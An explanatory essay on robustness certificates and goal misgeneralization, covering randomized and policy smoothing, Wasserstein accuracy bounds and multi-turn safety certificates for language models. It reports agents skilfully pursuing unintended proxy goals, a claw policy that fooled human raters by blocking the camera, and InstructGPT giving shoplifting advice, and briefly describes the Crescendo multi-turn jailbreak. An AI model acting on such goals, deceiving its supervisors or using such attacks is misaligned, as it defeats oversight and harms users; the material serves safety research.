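# Which deployment shifts can be described as bounded perturbations and which cannot

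## Distribution shift, perturbations and learned goals

*Distribution shift* is any difference between the situations in which developers trained or tested a machine-learning system and those it encounters in use. Shifts happen routinely, as when a camera lens gathers dust, a road sign takes on a new meaning, a company gives its software assistant access to a payment system, or rival traders adjust once they notice how an automated bidder behaves. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities from Singapore's AI safety institute, calls a system robust if it keeps behaving as intended across a wide range of circumstances, including unfamiliar inputs and inputs designed to make it fail.

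Researchers in adversarial robustness study changes that are small by some measure, and can sometimes prove that no such change will alter a system's output. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent remains capable after a shift but pursues a goal nobody intended. For these proofs to apply to goal misgeneralization, the shift must first be small by the measure they use.

### Agents, policies and rewards

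In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a numerical reward. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) uses a simple case in which the agent sees a 128-by-128-pixel picture of a maze and moves up, down, left or right at each turn. Reaching an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, gives a reward of +1 and ends the episode. Every other move gives a reward of −0.1, and the episode stops after 200 moves if the agent has not reached the object. The total reward is 0.6 for a five-move route and 0.1 for a ten-move route, so the agent does best by taking the shortest route to the cross.

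An agent's *policy*, written π and usually implemented as a neural network, is the rule that turns its observations into actions. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) scores a policy by its expected return, the average over many episodes of the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training adjusts the policy until the return is high in the training environments, but does not directly constrain what the policy does elsewhere. A shift may change what the agent observes or how its surroundings respond to its actions.

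Brown and Young tested whether agents behave coherently in unfamiliar situations by placing 108 trained agents in mazes that held two objects, a choice the agents had never faced in training, and recording which object each agent reached first. The choices were mostly coherent. The researchers gave each object a single score, fitted on three quarters of the pairs, and these scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. The agents and mazes were toy examples, but the result gives a behavioural meaning to the claim that an agent has a goal outside its training, and it shows that training can produce such a goal without anyone specifying it.

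### Perturbations, tests and certificates

The vocabulary for small shifts comes largely from work on *adversarial examples*, inputs that an attacker designs to make a model give a wrong output. A *threat model* is a statement of which changes an attacker or the environment may make. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) say it should also cover the attacker's aims and knowledge, and they treat it as part of any defence. Without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or, if the attacker has no limits, trivial to refute, since the attacker could corrupt the model's weights or replace the input image with a different one.

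The *perturbation set* around an input x contains all the altered inputs that the threat model allows. It usually contains every input within some distance r of x, where r is the *budget*. A *norm* measures this distance by turning the list of changes into one number. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest single change.

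If noise changes the brightness of three pixels from 0.50, 0.20 and 0.90 to 0.53, 0.16 and 0.90, on a scale from 0 to 1, the changes are 0.03, −0.04 and 0. Their ℓ2 norm is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05 and their ℓ∞ norm is 0.04, so with a budget of 0.045 the altered picture is inside the ℓ∞ set but outside the ℓ2 set. The gap between the norms can grow with the number of pixels. A colour picture of 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152 brightness values. Raising each by 0.04, which adds a faint haze, gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.04 but an ℓ2 norm of nearly 8.9. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives 1 on both measures, so the haze is a much smaller change than this by ℓ∞ but a much larger one by ℓ2. Neither norm is the correct one, so whoever writes the threat model has to choose one and justify the choice.

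The usual defence of bounded perturbations is that a small enough change does not alter the correct answer. For example, a picture of a cat with a little noise is still a picture of a cat. Carlini and colleagues present this as an assumption and note that it does not suit every task. Someone disguising a malicious program can make edits of any size, as long as the program still does its damage and evades detection. Text also needs a different notion of distance. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, mention sets that an attacker reaches by inserting or deleting words or word fragments.

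Once a developer has defined the perturbation set, they can search it for failures. Random trials are unlikely to find rare ones. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. Deliberate attacks search much better because they follow the model's gradients towards an error, but an attack that finds nothing may only have been too weak. Defences that resisted the attacks known at the time have a poor record. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) recount in *Position* that researchers trained models to resist single-step attacks, others defeated this defence with multi-step attacks, and defensive distillation, introduced in response, was later defeated too. A model that resists every known attack could therefore still fail against a new one.

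A *certificate* replaces the search with a guarantee about the whole set. Zargarbashi and colleagues define it as a yes-or-no function of the input. If it returns yes for an input x and budget r, then

f(x̃) = f(x) for every x̃ with ‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ r,

where f is the model's output. Some methods establish this by tracking bounds through the network, others by a statistical argument that carries a stated chance of error. No future attack within the budget can then succeed, however ingenious, so long as the assumptions of the method hold. The guarantee runs in one direction only. A certificate is *sound*, meaning that a yes rules out any change of output, but not *complete*: a no may reflect a loose bound and not a real weakness. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes certificates as rigorous but often conservative for this reason.

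The definition itself has two limits. First, certificates usually hold only for particular inputs, and Carlini and colleagues point out that a proof about a specific set of examples does not cover examples outside it. Second, the formula guarantees *invariance*, meaning that the output stays the same throughout a set, whether or not that output is correct. Cullen and colleagues imagine a classifier that gives every input the same label with the same confidence, which would earn a certificate everywhere but be useless. There is also a practical limit for the largest models. As of mid-2026, Singapore AISI judged that quantitative verification could not yet give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave.

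### Skilful pursuit of the wrong goal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues illustrate the other problem with a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. In nearly all the training mazes, the cheese lies in the top-left corner, so a policy of going to the corner produces almost the same behaviour as a policy of going to the cheese, and either one collects nearly the full reward. Going to the corner is a *proxy goal*, one that matches the intended goal in training but diverges from it elsewhere. A maze with the cheese somewhere else is a *distinguishing case*, because the two goals require different actions there. If such mazes are rare in training, the training reward barely penalizes a mouse that has learned to go to the corner, even if they are common in use.

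Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, including an agent in the video game CoinRun that ran past the coin it should have collected. They define *goal misgeneralization* as a policy earning low reward after the shift while still acting in a goal-directed way. To make "goal-directed" precise, they compare two explanations of the policy's trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions it produces. The agent explanation treats the trajectory as the output of an optimizer of some reward function, and the device explanation treats it as the output of a fixed rule with no objective. Averaging over candidate reward functions gives the trajectory's probability under the agent explanation, p_agt(τ), and averaging over candidate devices gives its probability under the device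 explanation, p_dev(τ). The policy counts as goal-directed if p_agt(τ) exceeds p_dev(τ) on average.

In a small grid world, where Langosco and colleagues could calculate both quantities, the definition classified the policies correctly. A policy that reliably walked to the goal's former location had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent, while one that got stuck when its starting point moved had a probability of 0.067. The calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments, so in CoinRun they proposed a plausible proxy goal and checked it against the agent's behavior.

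Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) add in *Goal Misgeneralization* that the model must also have the capabilities that the intended goal requires in the new setting. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the model has these capabilities, does not use them for the intended goal, and behaves in a way that fits some other goal. Shah and colleagues provisionally count a model as capable of a task if it needs little tuning, compared with learning from scratch, to perform the task well. Their definition of goal misgeneralization applies to any learning system, whereas Langosco and colleagues formalize theirs for reinforcement learning.

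The two definitions can disagree. Suppose the new mazes put the cheese behind an unfamiliar latched door, and the mouse goes to the corner instead. Reward is low and the behaviour is goal-directed, so the case meets Langosco and colleagues' definition. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, it depends on whether brief extra training would get the mouse through the door. If it would not, this is a failure of capability. The added condition is useful in practice because it distinguishes a mouse that needs to learn to work latches from one that already can but heads for the corner anyway. Both definitions are based on behaviour and do not require the policy to contain an internal goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a more recent formal version with the same core, in which the agent remains robustly capable with respect to some other objective while doing very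 badly on the original one.

Shah and colleagues set three criteria for their own examples. The model must behave well in training and badly after the shift, with no further training in between. It must still show clear capabilities after the shift. And an observer must be able to attribute a goal to it, which means finding some non-trivial task on which its behaviour after the shift is near-optimal.

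One example shows what the criteria exclude. An agent must visit coloured spheres in an order that it does not know at the start. In training it often has a partner that visits them correctly, and it learns to follow the partner. When the agent's view is flipped upside down, it gets stuck near the top of the map and does nothing coherent. This is a *capability failure*, and it does little harm, since an agent that does nothing or moves at random usually ends with a reward of 0 or 1. When the partner is instead replaced by one that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still avoids the obstacles skilfully and follows it, accumulating penalties even though it can observe its own past rewards. Its skill at following makes the outcome worse, and it scores far below a random policy.

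Making an agent more capable can therefore be the wrong remedy. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers an agent that plans using a learned model of how the world responds to actions and a learned model of which outcomes bring reward. Improving the world model would normally make the agent blunder less, but if the reward model is systematically wrong, the improvement lets the agent plan more competently towards the wrong outcome.

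A wrongly specified reward is a different fault from goal misgeneralization, although the two can look similar from outside. Ngo and colleagues cite a policy trained on human approval to grasp a ball with a claw. It learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera so that it seemed to be grasping the ball, and its supervisors rewarded it. That policy scored well on mistaken feedback, whereas in goal misgeneralization the feedback is correct and the policy scores badly on its training reward after the shift. Shah and colleagues describe the difference in terms of underspecification, meaning that the training data fit more than one goal and do not determine which one the model will learn.

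Telling the two faults apart requires knowing how a system was trained as well as how it behaves. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice when asked about stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suspected that it had seen few harmful questions in training and had learned to be informative even when the answer could do harm. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred such answers, in which case the fault lay in the feedback. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings had been noisy, and Shah and colleagues did not decide between the explanations.

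A certificate and a learned goal both concern what a policy does in situations that its training did not include, so evidence about one can be mistaken for evidence about the other. If a developer proves that no perturbation within a stated bound will change what a system does, how much should that raise confidence that the system will pursue the intended goal in use?

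## What a robustness certificate proves

Every certificate lets some things vary and holds others fixed, and its value as evidence about a deployed system depends on both. A proof that an image classifier tolerates noise assumes that the correct label stays the same, and a proof that a game-playing agent keeps scoring assumes that the rules of the game do. Certificates for classifiers, agents and whole datasets can all be produced by deliberately adding random noise and calculating how much it masks an attacker's change.

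### Randomized smoothing of a classifier

*Randomized smoothing* turns any classifier into one with a certificate. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published the standard version in 2019, and *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) describes it and extends it to agents. Given a trained network f that labels pictures, the smoothed classifier g makes many copies of a picture x, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every brightness value, runs f on each copy and returns the most frequent label. The procedure needs only f's outputs, so it works for large networks of any design.

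Suppose f labels a noisy copy of x "cat" with probability pA and "dog", the runner-up, with probability pB. An attacker shifts x by a distance r in the ℓ2 norm. The noisy copies of the original and altered pictures follow two Gaussian distributions with the same standard deviation σ and centres r apart. If r is small compared with σ, the distributions overlap heavily, so a label that is very common in one cannot be rare in the other.

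The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, makes this exact. Consider all the classifiers that answer "cat" on a share pA of the first cloud. The one that answers "cat" least often on the second cloud has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's shift. For this worst case, the probability of "cat" at the altered picture is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function. By the same reasoning, the probability of "dog" can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). Since Φ always increases, "cat" keeps its lead as long as

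Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ > Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ.

Solving for r gives the certified radius

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the two inverse values are about 2.33 and −2.33, so R is about 1.16. At half that distance, "cat" still gets at least about 88% of the votes, and at the full radius the worst case is a tie.

On a colour picture of 128 by 128 pixels, a radius of 1.16 covers a uniform haze that changes each brightness value by only about 0.005, but it also covers changing a single value from 0 to 1.

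The radius grows in proportion to σ if the probabilities stay the same, but noisier pictures are harder to recognize. If doubling σ to 1 lowered pA to 0.80 and raised pB to 0.20, the radius would shrink to 0.84. Sampling also limits the radius, because the developer has to estimate pA from a finite number of noisy copies. If the model classifies all 1,000 copies as "cat", the developer can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that pA is at least 0.993, which caps the radius at about 1.23 for σ = 0.5.

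The certificate applies to g and not to the original network f. It assumes a setting with no reward, in which the classifier labels one picture from a fixed list and nothing afterwards depends on the choice. The correct label is assumed to be the same for every picture within the radius, but the calculation doesn't use it. If f labels a fox as a cat on 99% of the noisy copies, g will make the same mistake on every picture within a distance of 1.16.

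### Certifying an agent's total reward

An agent acts many times, and each action affects what it meets next. Kumar and colleagues therefore give the attacker a budget for the whole episode. At step t the environment is in a state sₜ, the agent receives an observation of it, and the attacker adds a perturbation εₜ to that observation. The attacker may choose any sequence with

√(‖ε₁‖² + ‖ε₂‖² + …) ≤ B.

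A budget of 1 allows a perturbation of 0.1 on each of 100 steps, 0.5 on each of four steps, or 1 on a single step. In the video game Pong, a good attacker would save the budget for when the ball is close to the agent's paddle. The attacker can also choose each perturbation based on all the earlier states, observations and actions.

The defence, *policy smoothing*, adds fresh Gaussian noise to every observation before passing it to the policy. The agent acts on the noisy observation without taking a majority vote. The proof for classifiers does not carry over directly, because an agent's action can reveal something about the noise it has just received, and the attacker can use this to choose the next perturbation. The observations over a whole episode then no longer follow a shifted copy of the original Gaussian distribution.

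Kumar and colleagues repair the proof in two steps. They first show that an attacker gains nothing by acting at random, because for every randomized attacker some deterministic one does at least as much damage. They then show that, in the worst case over all games and policies, no attacker can do better than spend the whole budget on one number in the first observation. What remains is two clouds with centres B apart, as in the case of a single picture. If the smoothed agent achieves some result with probability at least p when nobody attacks it, then under any attack within the budget it achieves that result with probability at least

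Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

With σ = 0.5, an agent that wins 95% of its games is guaranteed to win at least 74% under a perturbation budget of 0.5, and at least 36% under a budget of 1.

Applying the formula to every possible score gives a bound on the average reward. Suppose a game pays 0, 1 or 2 points, and the agent earns at least 1 point with probability 0.95 and 2 points with probability 0.80. Its average score is the sum of these probabilities, 1.75. If B is half of σ, the formula lowers them to 0.874 and 0.634, so the certified average is 1.51. In practice, the developer runs thousands of episodes to estimate the probabilities and subtracts a margin for sampling error before applying the formula. Kumar and colleagues also construct a one-step game in which an attacker reduces the agent's performance exactly to the bound, so nobody can improve the formula without assuming something about the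 game.

An alternative is to certify that each single action stays the same, as Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, do for agents that rank their actions by *Q-value*, an estimate of the reward to come after each action. They average the Q-values over noisy copies of the observation and rescale them to lie between 0 and 1. If q₁ is the score of the best action and q₂ that of the runner-up, the action cannot change within the radius

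(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)),

which has the same form as the radius for a classifier. For σ = 0.5, q₁ = 0.8 and q₂ = 0.5 it is about 0.21.

If every action in an episode stays the same, so does the total reward. But if the guarantee fails at even one step, the agent may take a different action and reach states it would otherwise have avoided, and the guarantee for the total becomes uninformative or impractical to compute. Wu and colleagues found that some states in Pong tolerate much larger perturbations than others, and that the weaker states recur periodically. They also derive bounds on total reward, though with a separate perturbation budget for each step. A certificate for the total reward itself can hold even if a perturbation makes the agent move its paddle the wrong way while the ball is far off, as long as the score does not suffer. Certifying the total directly also works for continuous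 actions, such as a car's acceleration, where single-action certificates of this kind do not apply.

A reward certificate is more informative than a guarantee of invariance because it includes the level of reward. A policy that ignores its observations can be certified only for the reward it collects, but in a predictable game that could be the maximum. Kumar and colleagues ran their Atari games with some randomness in how the agent's actions take effect, because without it an agent could memorize a winning sequence of moves and repeat it without using its observations. A small change in the game could make such an agent fail, even though no attack on its observations would affect it.

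### Results on games and the methods that followed

The 2021 experiments used four standard tasks. In Cartpole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, and in Mountain Car, it has 999 steps to drive a car to its destination. In the Atari games Pong and Freeway, it receives 84-by-84-pixel greyscale images. Kumar and colleagues shortened Pong to a single point, which takes about 100 steps, and stopped Freeway after 250 steps. They computed each bound from 10,000 episodes, at 95% confidence.

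In Pong and Cartpole, the smoothed agents were guaranteed a higher average reward against any attacker within the budget than undefended agents earned under one practical attack. This comparison favors the undefended agents, because they faced only one attack. The researchers claimed this result only for those two tasks, although they also computed lower bounds for Freeway and Mountain Car. When they attacked the smoothed agents, the agents earned considerably more than the lower bound, but the researchers could not tell whether the bound was loose or the attack was weak.

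The method gave no useful bound for a full game of Pong, which continues until one side has scored 21 points. The formula has to allow for games in which one early perturbation spoils all later rewards, whereas in Pong each point is nearly a fresh start. To disturb every point, an attacker needs a total budget that grows with the square root of the number of points, while the amount of noise the agent can tolerate stays the same. If attacking one point takes a budget of 0.5, attacking 21 points takes about 2.3. With σ = 0.5, a probability of 0.95 then has a certified lower bound below 0.002. The same arithmetic would apply to any agent that works through a long series of loosely connected tasks.

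Later work has tightened the bounds and widened the choice of norms. *ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) replaces the score-by-score calculation with an optimization over all the ways an attacker could change the distribution of episodes. Its bounds for ℓ2 attacks were tighter, especially in Freeway at large budgets, although the advantage shrank as the smoothing noise grew. It also certifies against an attacker who overrides the agent's actions, where the budget is the number of actions altered. This attacker can only replace an action with another from the agent's existing list.

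*CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) changes the training but keeps the same certificate. It trains the network to widen the gap between the Q-values of the best action and the runner-up, while a second network, trained in the usual way, keeps the estimates realistic. The largest gain came in a version of Cartpole where the agent uses the last five observations. With σ = 0.4 and budgets between 0.2 and 1.0, the certified reward was twice that of agents trained with noise alone. Gains on Atari games were smaller, and the Pong experiments still used a single point. Training for Pong took about 28 GPU-hours instead of 13. Wang and colleagues describe a trade-off in existing methods, whose certified reward drops quickly towards zero as the budget grows.

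An average can hide disasters, and a 2026 certificate addresses this. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, bound the quantity

(1/β) log E[exp(β × total reward)],

where E stands for the average over episodes and β is a negative number. For small β this is roughly the mean plus β/2 times the variance, so unreliable agents score lower. With β = −0.1, an agent that always earns 10 points scores 10, while one that earns 0 or 20 with equal probability scores only about 5.7. Li and colleagues tested agents on Cartpole, a simulated lunar landing and a machine-replacement problem, with landing budgets between 0 and 1. Training agents to avoid risk generally raised the certified bounds, most clearly at large budgets, but too much caution eventually lowered them. One step of the argument is weaker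 than in the 2021 proof. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker perturbs only the first observation, including for norms other than ℓ2, whereas Kumar and colleagues derived that worst case for the ℓ2 norm.

The certificates against perturbed observations all keep the world itself fixed. The attacker can make the ball in Pong appear to be somewhere else, but the ball stays where it is, and the true state still determines the reward and what happens next. Wang et al. and Li et al. both state this explicitly. The available actions and the reward function also stay the same, and the right behaviour is whatever earns the most reward. The proof assumes very little about how the environment works, but p is measured by playing in one particular environment, so if the rules change, the developer has to measure p again before the formula gives any guarantee. Moving the cheese in a mouse's maze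 changes the state, including where the reward is, so no value of B covers it.

### Accuracy on a shifted dataset

When conditions change, a developer may care more about overall accuracy than about any particular picture. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2022) proves a bound on how far accuracy can fall. It measures the shift by the *Wasserstein distance* between two collections of examples, which is the smallest average distance between partners over all ways of pairing each example in one collection with an example in the other. If the pairing with the smallest average moves two of four pictures by 0, one by 0.2 and one by 0.8, the Wasserstein distance is 0.25, although one picture has moved more than three times as far.

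The model adds noise to each input once and classifies the result. For a model smoothed in this way, Kumar and colleagues show that

|accuracy before the shift − accuracy after it| ≤ ψ(ε),

where ε is the Wasserstein distance and ψ depends on the noise. For Gaussian noise and ℓ2 distance,

ψ(ε) = erf(ε/(2√2σ)) = 2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1.

Here erf is the error function, which is commonly used to express normal probabilities. With σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, the bound on the loss in accuracy is about 0.20, so a model with 90% accuracy on the original data keeps at least 70% after the shift. At ε = 1 the bound rises to 0.68, and the guarantee is of little use.

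The proof starts with one pair of pictures at distance d. Their noisy versions form two overlapping clouds, and ψ(d) is the most that the probability of any event, including a correct answer from the model, can differ between them. Averaging ψ(d) over all pairs bounds the loss of accuracy for the whole collection. Because the curve of ψ flattens as d grows, this average is never more than ψ of the average distance. For the four pictures above, ψ is 0, 0, 0.16 and 0.58, with an average of 0.18, just under the formula's bound of 0.20.

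The bound does not guarantee robustness for any single picture. It assumes a limit only on the average change, so an attacker can leave robust pictures alone and make larger changes to vulnerable ones. Kumar and colleagues built such an attacker, and it reduced an undefended model's accuracy far below the level they could certify for the smoothed model. The certificate is quick to compute, though, taking about 25 seconds with 100,000 samples at 99.9% confidence.

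Distance can be defined by the parameters of a transformation instead of by differences between pixels. Kumar and colleagues also define a colour shift by three numbers, one each for red, green and blue. The shift multiplies each colour channel by 2 raised to its number, then rescales the picture so that its brightest value is 1. For example, (1, −1, 0) doubles the red, halves the green and leaves the blue unchanged before rescaling. The size of this shift is √2, however many pixels change. If no colour shift turns one picture into the other, the distance between them is infinite. Other certificates cover rotations and similar transformations, which also have a few natural parameters.

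The researchers tested colour shifts on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. When they added Gaussian noise to the three colour values, certified accuracy fell as the shift grew. They then replaced the noise with a procedure that picks one of the three colour channels at random, rescales it to full brightness and sets the other two to zero. Colour shifts don't change the result of this procedure, so ψ is 0 and certified accuracy is 87.1% at every finite distance. For hue shifts, randomly rotating all hues likewise gave 87.9%. These guarantees are so strong because the model discards the information that the shift alters. This does little harm on CIFAR-10, where colour matters little to an object's class, but the same procedure would be a poor choice for a task where the answer depends on the balance of colours.

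The treatment of labels sets the outer limit of this certificate. Each example is a pair (x, y) of a picture and its correct label, and the distance between two examples is

d((x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂)) = the distance from x₁ to x₂ if y₁ = y₂, and ∞ otherwise.

The distance between an old example and a new one is infinite if their correct labels differ, even when the picture is the same. Even one such pair in a million makes the average distance infinite, so any pairing with a finite average must match each old example with a new one that has the same label.

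The certificate also doesn't cover changes in the mix of classes. If cats made up 10% of the pictures in testing and make up 11% in use, some pictures have to be matched with pictures that have a different label, so the Wasserstein distance is infinite. Yet if the pictures within each class stay the same, this change can lower accuracy by at most one percentage point, so the certificate excludes some shifts that do little or no harm along with the harmful ones.

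If two equally common labels, such as "cat" and "dog", swap meanings, their proportions stay the same, and the pairing with the smallest average distance matches old cat pictures with dog pictures now labelled "cat". For colour shifts, the distance is still infinite because recolouring does not turn a cat into a dog. The ℓ2 distance is finite but too large to give a useful guarantee. Two CIFAR-10 pictures that differ by 0.2 in each of their 3,072 brightness values are about 11 apart, and with σ = 0.5 the bound allows the model to lose almost all its accuracy at that distance.

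The certificate thus assumes that each example's correct label, the list of possible labels and the scoring method stay fixed, and that nothing in the world reacts to the predictions. Kumar and colleagues say that they consider only shifts that change the inputs but not the labels, and they name weather patterns, user preferences and facial expressions as harder cases for future work.

### Conversations with language models

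Early certificates for language models covered small changes to a single input, for example every prompt within a few edits of a given one. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantee to whole conversations. In each turn, the attacker observes the state of the conversation and chooses a message within a small distance of a reference message, such as five edited characters. The paper certifies the lowest probability, over all such attackers, that the conversation stays safe through k turns.

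The simplest bound multiplies the per-turn probabilities of staying safe. If the model stays safe with probability at least p in every turn, whatever happened in earlier turns, it stays safe for k turns with probability at least pᵏ. With p = 0.95 this gives 0.60 for ten turns, 0.36 for twenty and 0.08 for fifty, so the bound meets a requirement of 0.90 for at most two turns. Liu and colleagues prove that no better bound is possible without further assumptions, because in a system without memory the turns are independent and the product is exact.

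Two assumptions can give a better lower bound on the probability that a conversation stays safe. The first is that conversations fall into clusters and seldom move between them, which allows separate bounds for staying in a cluster and for switching. In a twenty-turn example, the conversation stays safe with probability 0.98 in each of 17 turns within clusters and 0.7 in each of three switches. The bound for the whole conversation is then 0.24, compared with 0.12 when every turn is assigned a probability of 0.9. The second assumption is that, with probability at least β in each turn, the conversation remains safe and keeps a set fraction of its distance from the unsafe region. The bound after k turns is then βᵏ, so β = 0.98 keeps the probability above 0.90 for five turns.

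Liu and colleagues tested six models, including LLaMA-2, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old. Observed safety exceeded the certified bound in every setting, by a reported 0.19 to 0.30. These results are encouraging, but they do not show that the bound's assumptions hold. The assumption about β must hold for every safe state and every permitted attacker, but the researchers estimated β by sampling.

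This certificate assumes that the model, the reference messages and the definition of a safe conversation stay fixed. It also assumes that the model can only reply with text and that there is no reward beyond staying safe. In the main experiments, a detector determined what counted as safe by combining refusal patterns with a list of unsafe keywords, so its mistakes affect the results. The most important restriction is that the attacker can alter characters but cannot freely choose the topic. In the Crescendo attack, a user steers the conversation towards harmful content over several turns. This attack succeeded almost every time against commercial models in fewer than ten turns. Liu and colleagues tested attacks of this style but state that the formal guarantee does not cover them.

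## Five conditions for treating a shift as a bounded perturbation

The certificates for pictures, games and conversations all prove that some property of the system holds for every altered case in a set. Such a proof covers a real shift only if the shift lies inside the set and the designers still want the property there. Five conditions follow: a shared interface, a measurable distance, a justified budget, a known right answer, and a set that does not grow in response to the system.

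### What each condition requires

A *shared interface* means that the system receives the same kinds of input and can produce the same kinds of output before and after the shift. The proofs compare f(x) with f(x̃), so f has to accept both inputs and choose from the same list of outputs for each. Suppose a company certifies an assistant that can only write replies to customers, and later lets it issue refunds. Rewording a customer's message can't represent this change, because the change gives the assistant a new action, and the certificate doesn't cover when a refund is acceptable. Some mismatches are easy to repair. If a new camera has four times as many pixels, the developer can shrink its pictures to the old size and certify the model on those.

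A *measurable distance* gives the shift a finite size that the proof can turn into a bound on behaviour. Gaussian smoothing does this through the ratio r/σ. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) models a change in the situations a system meets as a ball around the original distribution, on the explicit condition that the change can be quantified. A change of topic in a conversation can fail this condition. The edited characters can be counted, but the count is not a reliable measure of the change in danger, because a few edits can make a harmless question dangerous and a complete paraphrase can leave it harmless.

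The developer also needs a *justified budget*. Before deployment, they must have a reason to expect real changes to stay within the budget, such as a sensor's specification or records of past variation. Otherwise, they can set the budget to whatever radius the method happens to certify. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to evade an automated copyright filter. The viewers want the stream to stay up and will put up with cropping, a wide border or a recording of a television screen. A budget based on what a person would fail to notice therefore doesn't limit the changes this attacker can make.

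The limit on a shift can also be too loose. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, consider a model that predicts disease from a patient's age, whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test, and the test's result. They describe a change in testing policy by a number δ added to the log-odds of a test, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of a test to the chance of no test. If doctors test 80% of sick patients, δ = −0.5 lowers this to 71% and δ = −5 lowers it to under 3%. Without a limit on δ, the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. An indirect limit may not help. In another of their examples, requiring the model to handle the worst 20% of cases within each group leads to the same absurd worst case. They conclude that only knowledge of the field can separate plausible shifts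 from implausible ones.

A *known right answer* either stays fixed throughout the set or changes by a rule that the designers can write down in advance. For example, if a driving system sees a mirror image of the road, the correct steering angle changes sign, and a developer could try to certify that the output does too. If the right answer changes without such a rule, a proof that the output stays the same can guarantee a mistake. Suppose a warehouse robot takes boxes with red tags to the returns desk, and the company then decides that red means urgent. The camera images have not changed, so the certificate still holds, but the robot now takes every urgent box to the returns desk.

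The last condition is that the *set does not grow in response to the system*. The perturbation set in a certificate depends on the input x and the budget, but not on the model f. If it did, a developer who deployed a more robust model would also change what the model had to withstand. For example, a copyright filter might have a certificate for streams cropped by up to 10%. Once it starts blocking those streams, pirates can crop by 20%, because their viewers will still watch. The proof is still correct, but it doesn't cover the streams the pirates now use.

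An attacker who studies the model's weights and adapts within a fixed set does not break this condition, because the certificate covers every change the attacker could choose. Carlini and colleagues expect evaluations to assume such an attacker, but they hold attackers to the stated limits. If researchers claim that a defence resists changes with an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.5, an attack that uses a larger change may show that the defence has little practical value, but it does not refute the claim.

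Gilmer and colleagues explain that the order of moves matters because an attacker who has to commit first produces a fixed distribution of inputs, which the defender can sample and train on, while an attacker who moves after seeing the model does not. A certificate removes the second attacker's advantage, but only within its set. The developer could restore the condition by declaring a larger set from the start, such as every crop that viewers would tolerate, but would then have to justify a much larger budget and find a model that still works throughout that set.

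### Which parts of an interaction the conditions suit

An agent's situation can change in several places. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, divide one step of interaction into five components. With s for the state, o for the observation, a for the action, s′ for the next state and r for the reward, the probability of a step is

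p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′).

The first factor is the distribution of states at the start of an episode. The others describe how the agent observes the state, how its policy produces an action when it runs on actual hardware, how the world responds, and how the environment assigns reward. A shift is a change in at least one of these mechanisms. For example, a change in the rule that moves obstacles is a shift, but obstacle movement under a fixed rule is not, even though the agent sees something different at every step.

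Shifts in the observation component fit the five conditions best. A noisier camera still produces images of the same size, a norm can measure the noise, and the camera's specification can justify a noise budget. The noise doesn't change the true state, so the best action in that state stays the same, although heavy noise may make it hard to identify.

A change in policy implementation fits the description of a bounded perturbation about as well when the change is numerical rounding. If a cheaper chip rounds each Q-value to the nearest 0.1, no value changes by more than 0.05, so the best action stays the best whenever its Q-value is more than 0.1 above the next highest.

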